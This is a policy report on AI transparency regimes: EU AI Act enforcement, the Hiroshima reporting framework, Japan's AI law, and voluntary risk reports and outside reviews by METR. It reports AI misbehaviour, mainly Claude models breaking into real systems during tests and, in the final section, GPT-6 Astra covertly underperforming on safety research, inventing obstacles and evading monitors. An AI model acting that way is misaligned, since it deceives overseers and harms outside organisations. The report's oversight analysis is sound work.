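The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, identifies four powers in the act:

- Article 91 lets the Office demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself and obtain the access it needs.
- Article 93 lets it require corrective measures, which can include taking a model off the market.
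- Article 101 lets it fine the company.

The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (outlined in Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The 3% figure is the higher one for companies with more than €500 million in turnover. For a company with €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far more than the $1 million that California can seek for a violation. A fine of that size could easily exceed what a company would gain by releasing a model a few weeks early.

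It is less clear how far these powers extend to models still in testing. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in METR's comparison, excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's view that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its large training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. Gori describes the act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market.

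A ban on sales would also do little about a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and switched to another. Pandit suggests checking whether companies are keeping their promises in the Code. This might partly avoid the legal dispute, because signatories have agreed to manage risks during development as well as after release. Pandit also wants regulators to clarify which precautions they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company solves a safety problem.

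### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

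Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the advice they receive, and how they monitor a model after its release. A model report or its supporting documents should cover all of these subjects. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some.

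The Commission also wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright and their summaries of training data. This may explain headlines like Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), which linked the summer's safety incidents to requests sent to dozens of companies. Probably far fewer companies received questions about safety.

In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

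The next month, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises the report. The Office sent formal requests because it had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. These are the same three topics as in August, so the requests may be the same ones. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers the incidents.

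A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still does not answer. As of early December, the Office does not seem to have fined any company or taken a model off the market. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and the answers to the first requests may lead to stronger action. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, considers such requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the act.

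The Office may also need more people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Its reviewers have to judge tests on subjects from virology to hacking, and reports on the leading models need regular updates. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing, and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, told Soares that the Office already has the legal powers but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena.

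The EU has amended other parts of the AI Act through a law called the AI Omnibus. It postpones the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. This should also delay the fundamental rights impact assessments in Article 27. A new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual explicit content took effect on 2 December 2026. None of these changes affects the model report.

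## Reporting on request: the Hiroshima framework and Japan's AI law

European officials can fine a company that ignores their questions. Under some other schemes, officials can request information, publish what they receive and recommend better practice, but a company that doesn't respond faces no penalty. The Hiroshima framework's international questionnaire and Japan's AI law, both from 2025, show how AI companies respond to such requests.

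### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In May 2023, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Hiroshima and started a joint process on AI. By December, their ministers had adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The G7 then asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor who was following the code. The resulting questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes it as a standardised way for organisations to show how their practices match the code. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application* names 13 companies that committed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

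The first version had 39 questions in seven sections:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks, including through testing and incident reports;
- how it manages those risks and protects its systems and data;
- whether it publishes clear information on what its systems can and can't do;
- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
- how it tells people that they are dealing with AI-generated content;
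- what research it does or pays for on safety and harm to society;
- how it tries to spread the benefits of AI.

The first four sections cover much of what an AI impact report should contain, but the answers can describe a whole company instead of a particular model. The OECD publishes every report on its website under the submitting organisation's name, without reviewing, verifying or redacting it. It tells organisations to leave out confidential material, so governments learn only what the public learns. If Northmoor, the imaginary developer, found that its model could break into water treatment plants, it could write that it tests for cyber risks, but it could not safely include the result.

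### Who answered

By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 under a revised version of the framework. The participants include Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. This variety helps show how different organisations manage AI, but it makes the number of reports a poor measure of what governments know about frontier models.

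Among the large developers, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both rounds, and Google probably did too. Meta and xAI reported in neither. All 13 companies that made a commitment at the launch seem to have kept it in 2025, although Amazon's report came out on 31 October, more than six months after the first deadline.

Later pledges have been less reliable so far. The OECD (2026) listed 55 organisations that had promised to use the revised version when it launched in May, and about 20 of them had reported by late November. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those that had not. Anthropic reported although it was not on the list. The organisations that had not reported may still do so, because the OECD accepts reports at any time, but they missed the September cut-off for its next analysis. At least 15 of the 25 organisations from the first round have reported again.

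### What reviewers found in the answers

The OECD's own analysis was fairly positive. Many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, according to *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, EACCNY's repost of the OECD's press release.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues were more critical in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026). They compared the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people in the field and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. A third of the reports linked heavily to other documents, which the organisations could later change or delete.

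Most answers were general and difficult to verify. Companies described red teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not separate their current practices from their plans. This was partly because many questions were only about whether an organisation did something. Northmoor could truthfully answer that outside experts test its models before release, without saying how long those experts had or what they found.

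Bogen and colleagues also noticed that developers under intense public scrutiny might give less detail than smaller firms, even though they had more staff to write the answers. Some mainly pointed to the frameworks and system cards they publish voluntarily. Linking to these documents saves work, and they may be better than answers written for the questionnaire, but readers then have to compare the developers themselves.

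The review found benefits too, mostly inside the companies. Answering the questions helped them decide who was responsible for what, bring scattered policies together and find gaps. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, cites similar feedback from participants. These organisations chose to take part, so their accounts may be more favourable than a typical company's. The review itself could be biased towards large developers, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, which published it, and one of its authors has since joined Amazon Web Services. However, it was not lenient towards those developers.

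Reports based on a voluntary questionnaire may be hard to make more comparable. Bogen and colleagues describe earlier interviews by University of Tokyo researchers, in which participants objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports. Companies with strong practices gain little from reporting if readers can't recognise those practices as strong, but making weak practices easier to recognise gives the companies that have them a reason to stop taking part. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped to develop the questionnaire submitted a report in the first round.

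The revised version has different questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI. It also covers agentic AI. These changes should reduce irrelevant answers, but the OECD still does not check whether the answers are true.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

Financial reporting has long had rules to make one company's figures comparable with another's. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft that the non-profit organisation published in July, tries to bring AI into this kind of reporting. It has four parts:

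- **Governance:** which directors and executives are responsible for AI, what they know about it, and whether failures affect executives' performance reviews.
- **Strategy:** how AI affects the company's business and finances, and how the company's plans affect people, society and the environment.
- **Management of impacts, risks and opportunities:** how the company finds and ranks problems, what it does about them, and how people it has harmed can obtain a remedy.
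- **Metrics and targets:** what the company measures, such as incidents, audit results or effects on jobs, and what it aims to achieve.

These recommendations cover a much wider range of effects on society than the catastrophic-risk laws do, including the number and quality of jobs, human rights, energy and water use, and harm to vulnerable groups. Suppose Northmoor's largest customer uses its model to replace 4,000 call-centre workers, and Northmoor's newest data centre takes water from a town with a shortage. Neither fact has to appear in a Californian transparency report, but both could belong in a report that follows the recommendations. But the draft covers dangerous capabilities and containment in much less detail, so a report that follows it could not replace a transparency report.

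A report should include information that is material, meaning that leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. The same fact can therefore be material in a sustainability report and not in a financial one. Allison-Hope and Wallace give the example of benchmark scores, which may help a researcher but are unlikely to mean much to an investor. Companies should leave out immaterial details because these can hide the important ones. This advice is sensible when readers face hundreds of pages, but the company decides what is material, and it might leave out the water shortage.

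The recommendations create no new duty, but they could help companies meet an existing one. Although none of the main sustainability standards has a section on AI, the European Union's standards require the companies they cover to disclose material topics even when no specific standard mentions them. The draft was still open for comments in September 2026, so it is too early to know whether companies will follow it.

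### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan put the power to ask into law. Its parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and all of it was in force by 1 September, according to Japan's Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. Most of the act concerns research, education and the use of AI in the economy. The government's official translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), contains four provisions that matter for reporting:

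- Article 7 requires businesses that develop, provide or use AI to cooperate with government measures.
- Article 13 tells the government to write guidelines that follow international norms.
- Article 16 tells it to collect information on AI, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and give guidance and advice based on the results.
- Article 25 lets the government's AI headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, ask anyone for cooperation when it finds this particularly necessary.

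The translation uses "must" for the duty to cooperate, but the act has no penalties. *APAC AI Monitor* (2025), a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells, treats the duty as non-binding. The act also does not list what a company has to report, set a deadline or explain how officials should protect trade secrets.

The act does not expressly let the government name a company that refuses to help. Article 16 allows officials to provide information to businesses and "other people", and to take other necessary measures. *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, an official summary, includes announcements to businesses and citizens among the government's tools. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* concludes that the government may publicly disclose relevant information. Naming a company therefore seems lawful, but the act has no procedure for it, such as a warning or a chance to reply.

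A minister named a company within five months of the act taking full effect. People had been using Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make sexualised images of others without their consent, and Japanese officials sent X written questions about how it prevented this (Invezz, *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide*, 2026). On 16 January 2026 Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said the government had asked X for immediate improvements and had received no response (The Vibes, *Japan launches probe into X’s AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns*, 2026). The government threatened "all possible measures" (Kwaak, *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action*, 2026). It is unclear whether officials were relying on Article 16. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had meanwhile restricted access to Grok, which the AI Promotion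 Act gives Japan no express power to do.

In August 2026 Japan's government also adopted principles that urge AI companies, including foreign ones, to disclose how they collect training data (The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026)). The draft used a "comply or explain" approach, in which a company either follows a principle or explains why it does not. The Japanese business association 新経済連盟 objected in *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）に対する提出意見案* (2026) that the draft did not make clear what would count as an adequate explanation. Amber V (2026) reports in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* that members of the public were sceptical because the principles are not binding.

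### Why Japan wants a stronger law

In October 2026 a government working group began to review the AI Promotion Act. Some members thought that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not others, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Another concern was that Article 16 deals with infringements of rights that have already happened, so it might not support a demand for information when officials only fear harm.

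The group's outline of 18 November disclosed that some companies had not cooperated with an investigation under Article 16. *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), a follow-up article in 日本時事新聞, points out that the outline did not name the companies or describe the investigation. If officials hoped that the threat of bad publicity would persuade companies to answer, they gave up that threat by keeping the names secret.

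The outline would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information. It covers models that criminals could use for cyberattacks or for terrorism with weapons such as pathogens, and models whose unexpected behaviour could cause serious disruption. It would include foreign services if enough people in Japan used them. A company could be punished for refusing to report or for disobeying an order to improve its safeguards, but not merely for having inadequate ones.

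On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill that ministers intend to submit to parliament (*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026). Faisal reports that the bill would allow on-site inspections, fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and up to a year in prison for individuals (*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, 2026). The maximum fine is lower than California's, but executives who would ignore a fine might take the prospect of prison seriously.

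### Requests or duties

Requests suit a field in which nobody yet knows which facts will be useful, because officials can easily revise their questions. The OECD replaced its questionnaire after less than 16 months, without a vote in any parliament, while Japan has to amend a statute. Requests are also cheap for governments, and companies may speak more openly to officials who can't punish them.

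The advantage in speed is smaller than it seems. The G7 adopted its code in December 2023, and the first large group of reports came out about 16 months later. California went from the veto of SB 1047 to a binding law in force in roughly 15 months. The Hiroshima process reached organisations in many countries, which a state law could not have done as easily, but participation was voluntary.

The companies that decline to answer are the bigger problem. They lose little by staying silent, so officials learn most about the companies most willing to talk. Meta and xAI did not answer the OECD, and X had not answered the Japanese government when Onoda spoke. Their silence doesn't prove that they are more dangerous, but officials would need their answers to find out.

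A legal duty would do less to fix vague answers. California's frameworks are compulsory, but OpenAI still conceded that part of its framework was ambiguous. To get useful detail, governments need to ask precise questions and have someone check the answers. The OECD could already ask for test scores without any new law. Some companies might then stop participating, and if they did, a legal duty would become necessary.

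Japan's proposed penalties are a reasonable compromise, because officials would still begin by asking and would punish only a refusal. The duty to answer could apply to a few frontier developers, while schools and transport operators continued to report voluntarily. Members of the working group worry about enforcing it abroad, since a rule that bound only Japanese firms would burden those firms and miss most of the leading models.

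The companies disagree about how far the duty should go. Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google asked the group to avoid duties that apply before release and to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan, which would probably exclude near misses.

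Anthropic also proposed that a Hiroshima report should count towards a company's legal duty to report, so that one document could serve several countries. This would save work, but the current Hiroshima report would be a poor substitute for a confidential one. The OECD does not verify it, the company has to leave out sensitive findings, and the OECD warns that taking part does not mean complying with any other framework. Governments could still use its questions for a common public section and require each developer to send its test results and security details to officials separately.

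## Risk reports that companies publish

Some developers already publish more about their risks than any law requires. Anthropic released a pilot risk report in 2025 and two full ones in 2026, and let outsiders review parts of them. In November 2026 OpenAI published research that makes one of its models look unreliable. These voluntary documents give some idea of how much governments could expect to learn without requiring disclosure.

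### Risk reports or safety cases

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, thinks companies should publish the evidence for and against danger instead of a safety case. People who have to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Redwood expects strong pressure to do this, because a company that couldn't make a good case would very likely go ahead anyway and would want its weak case to look convincing. In a risk report, a company can conclude that the risk is high. It can also decline to give an overall level if it includes all the significant evidence a reader would need to estimate one.

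Redwood would include:

- how well the company has kept its commitments on catastrophic risk;
- incidents such as misbehaviour by models, security breaches, and mistakes that could raise the risk if nobody corrected them;
- interviews with employees about the current risks and what they expect next;
- risks that the company can't rule out because it has too little evidence;
- the biggest problems with the company's processes and policies.

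California's ten topics do not include interviews. Interviews could be valuable because an engineer who suspects that a safeguard is failing may have no test result to prove it.

A company would redact only intellectual property that has little to do with the risk, and possibly details that are very dangerous to publish. If a redaction hid something important, the company would have to flag it. Outside experts with no financial conflict of interest would read the full text and check the redactions against the company's policy. Because the policy itself could be bad, they would also say publicly whether each redaction was reasonable and whether it removed key evidence.

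Ideally, Redwood would have outsiders work inside the company and write the whole report. METR tried something similar in early 2026, when it assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents (agents with aims their developers did not intend) at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

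The best argument for safety cases is that they put the burden of proof on developers. Evidence about frontier models is likely to be sparse, and companies can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it. If critics have to show that a model is dangerous, this lack of evidence could be taken as permission to continue, whereas a developer that has to show its model is safe, and can't, has a reason to stop. Redwood agrees that developers should carry the burden, but expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones, and doubts that a bad one would lead to strong action. It would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

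An official who can block a release should insist on a safety case, because finding no proof of danger is a poor reason to approve the release. None of the three American state laws gives an official that power, so a weak safety case would have few consequences for the developer. A risk report is more useful under these laws because it at least gives other people the evidence. The name alone may not change much, though. One reader of Redwood's essay doubted that calling the document a risk report would make its writers more willing to discuss extreme dangers.

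### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. The first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A complete rewrite in February 2026 introduced the reports. An April revision clarified that the company remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it (Anthropic, 2026), which is much weaker than the 2023 commitment.

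The second report came out on 14 August 2026 and covers the period up to 15 July. It assesses the risks from misaligned models, from AI that automates research, and from chemical and biological weapons. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the report is 186 pages long, and the company issues one every three to six months.

The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) outlines the company's argument about misalignment, which runs to more than 60 pages and makes eight claims. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known problems. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, how Anthropic trained the current ones, and the results of its alignment tests. The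 section then lists reasons the argument could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than staff believe. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviews the assessment.

Anthropic's report looks a lot like a safety case, since the company argues, claim by claim, that the risk is low. But the report also includes news that a company trying to look safe would probably have left out. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic did so even though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating.

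The report also disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be more capable than Anthropic's best released model. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2. California requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model, so the public might never have heard of Model 2 without the risk report.

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The risk is hard to judge partly because the company's best tests have become too easy, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Once models get nearly everything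 right, a test can't measure how much more they could do.

The most serious admission concerned the classifiers, or filters, that Anthropic uses to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on contractors' 133 million conversations with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most press coverage led with the misalignment rating instead, so many readers may have missed the admission.

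thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post, admits to having been sceptical of these reports and to having been wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it did not have to. The post adds a condition: this is good news only if the company isn't silently omitting the worst of it.

Readers of the public version can't check that themselves. Anthropic removed even the title of one appendix from the contents list of its February report. For the pilot, Anthropic (2025) gave two grounds for redaction: a passage would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The second ground is broader than Redwood's, because the company weighs its own commercial interest against the public's. But Anthropic showed all the redacted text to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions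 were appropriate.

Comparing one report with the next is also hard. Between February and August, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The new definitions may well be better, but readers now have to work out whether a different conclusion reflects a change in the models or in the definitions.

### What the reviewers found

METR's review of the February report is the clearest evidence on the quality of these reports. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing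 answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only source. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public claims that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response.

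This criticism was useful but late. METR published the review on 8 May, more than two months after the report. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the February report did not cover. Anthropic had published a separate document on that model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), in April, and the document's changelog records a correction three days later. It now makes clear that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. A reader of the first version could have thought the monitoring had passed a much harder test.

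METR has reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more private data. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks the models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement matters because an early warning threshold is meant to alert a company before a danger is high, and the company loses that lead time if it interprets borderline evidence too generously.

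METR published a longer study on the same day. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let it state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because other AI developers could use the confidential details to move faster. METR published a table of which evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

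Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could help rivals build dangerous models sooner. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's, because METR has criticised the company's evidence in public.

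Lawmakers have made a similar complaint about Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The company said the safeguards on its released products would have prevented this behaviour. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar of Texas objected that nobody outside the company can evaluate this claim while Anthropic withholds the logs.

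### Results from before and after safeguards

A test score can mean different things depending on whether the safeguards were on. Suppose Northmoor's new model correctly answers 70 of 100 questions about making a nerve agent, but only two with the company's filters on. If Northmoor publishes only the lower score, readers may think the model knows very little about nerve agents, even though someone who stole the weights or got around the filters would have the model that answers 70. If Northmoor publishes only the higher score, the product looks much more dangerous than the filtered version ordinary users get, and officials can't tell whether the filters work.

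The two scores together show how much the filters reduce the risk. A model that scores 70 without filters and 2 with them needs a great deal of protection from theft, because a thief could run it without the filters. If the score only falls from 3 to 2, the model needs little protection, at least for this risk.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research group FAR.AI, examines what leading companies disclose. It found that companies rarely test models both before and after mitigation, that they use different methods, and that they often describe the results too vaguely to inform policy. It recommends that companies be required to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, using standard methods, and that public safety reports meet a minimum standard of transparency.

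Anthropic's contractor conversations show why both sets matter. For eleven months, a test of the model without its biological weapons filters would have been a much better measure of what those contractors could obtain than a test with the filters on.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Risk reports cover a few severe dangers at the companies that choose to write them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares more companies on a wider range of subjects. Its researchers, from Stanford and several other universities, write 100 indicators, each describing something a company should disclose. They choose the companies, collect and score the information, and publish the results after letting the companies respond.

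For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. The index's indicators cover the resources that go into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and its use and effects on society.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public information |
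| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' own search for six |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

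The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much disclosure declined. Stanford HAI, a research institute, notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators. Every company also submitted a report in 2024, often with previously unpublished information, but six companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, did not in 2025. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

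The index also supports some of the criticism of safety testing. Companies publish many test results but often explain too little for anyone else to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects skill or memorized answers.

A company can score well without having safe models or saying much about catastrophic risk, because many of the points are for disclosures about matters such as training data and energy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies that sell mainly to other businesses earn about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources behind their models. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy. If so, commercial pressure can produce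 some kinds of transparency, but there is less reason to expect it to produce an account of how a model could help someone make a pandemic virus.

### Who checks the reports

An outsider who reads only the finished report has to rely on the company's choice of evidence. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it will let outsiders see the private information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

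Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories that it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

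These terms sound stricter than the ones METR described three weeks later for its two November reviews, when it said that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. If the October terms applied to those reviews, which is unclear, the categories are not very narrow in practice.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors, each within an agreed scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says the assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Four organisations with different specialities may notice more than a single assessor would. A delay could matter a great deal if it lasted until after a release, and the EU's Code limits such delays to 30 business days in most cases.

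Anthropic likens the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects this comparison because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it checks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

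Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR's funds come from individuals, charities and government bodies. This is an advantage over the Illinois audits, which the developer pays for. But unlike METR, which relies on Anthropic's invitation, the Illinois auditors will have a legal right to the materials they need.

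Anthropic also chooses its own reviewers, but since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve them. The trust is an independent body that helps choose the company's board. It can also ask for an outside review of a risk report.

Access has already had one practical benefit. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR did not discover the fourth case, but Anthropic might not have found it if it had not been preparing transcripts for an outside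 reader.

The size of that second search also supports Gyges's point about staff. Six people can't read 481 million transcripts, so they depend on the company's searches and on AI tools. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which is in early talks to become an evaluator, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). METR has acknowledged that the methods in its review of the 2025 pilot would not have been reliable if the developer had tried to game the review. Because METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, a blind spot at one small nonprofit could affect what the public learns about both companies.

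### OpenAI's bad news about GPT-6 Astra

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure the problem, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

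The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks included teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought the model would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of them. Instead, the model appeared to try and fail. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

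No law seems to have required OpenAI to publish this result, which was unwelcome news for a company that sells the model as a reliable worker. The disclosure shows that a leading developer will sometimes report a serious problem, with numbers, before it can fully explain the problem. Other developers can now run the same comparison on their own models.

OpenAI's disclosure doesn't show how often companies publish such findings, because outsiders have no list of the ones companies keep to themselves. OpenAI also chose when to publish, and people were already using the model by then. Two months before publication, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments that it had promised. A company can be open about one problem and silent about another without readers noticing. A legal duty to publish by a deadline would make at least some omissions visible.

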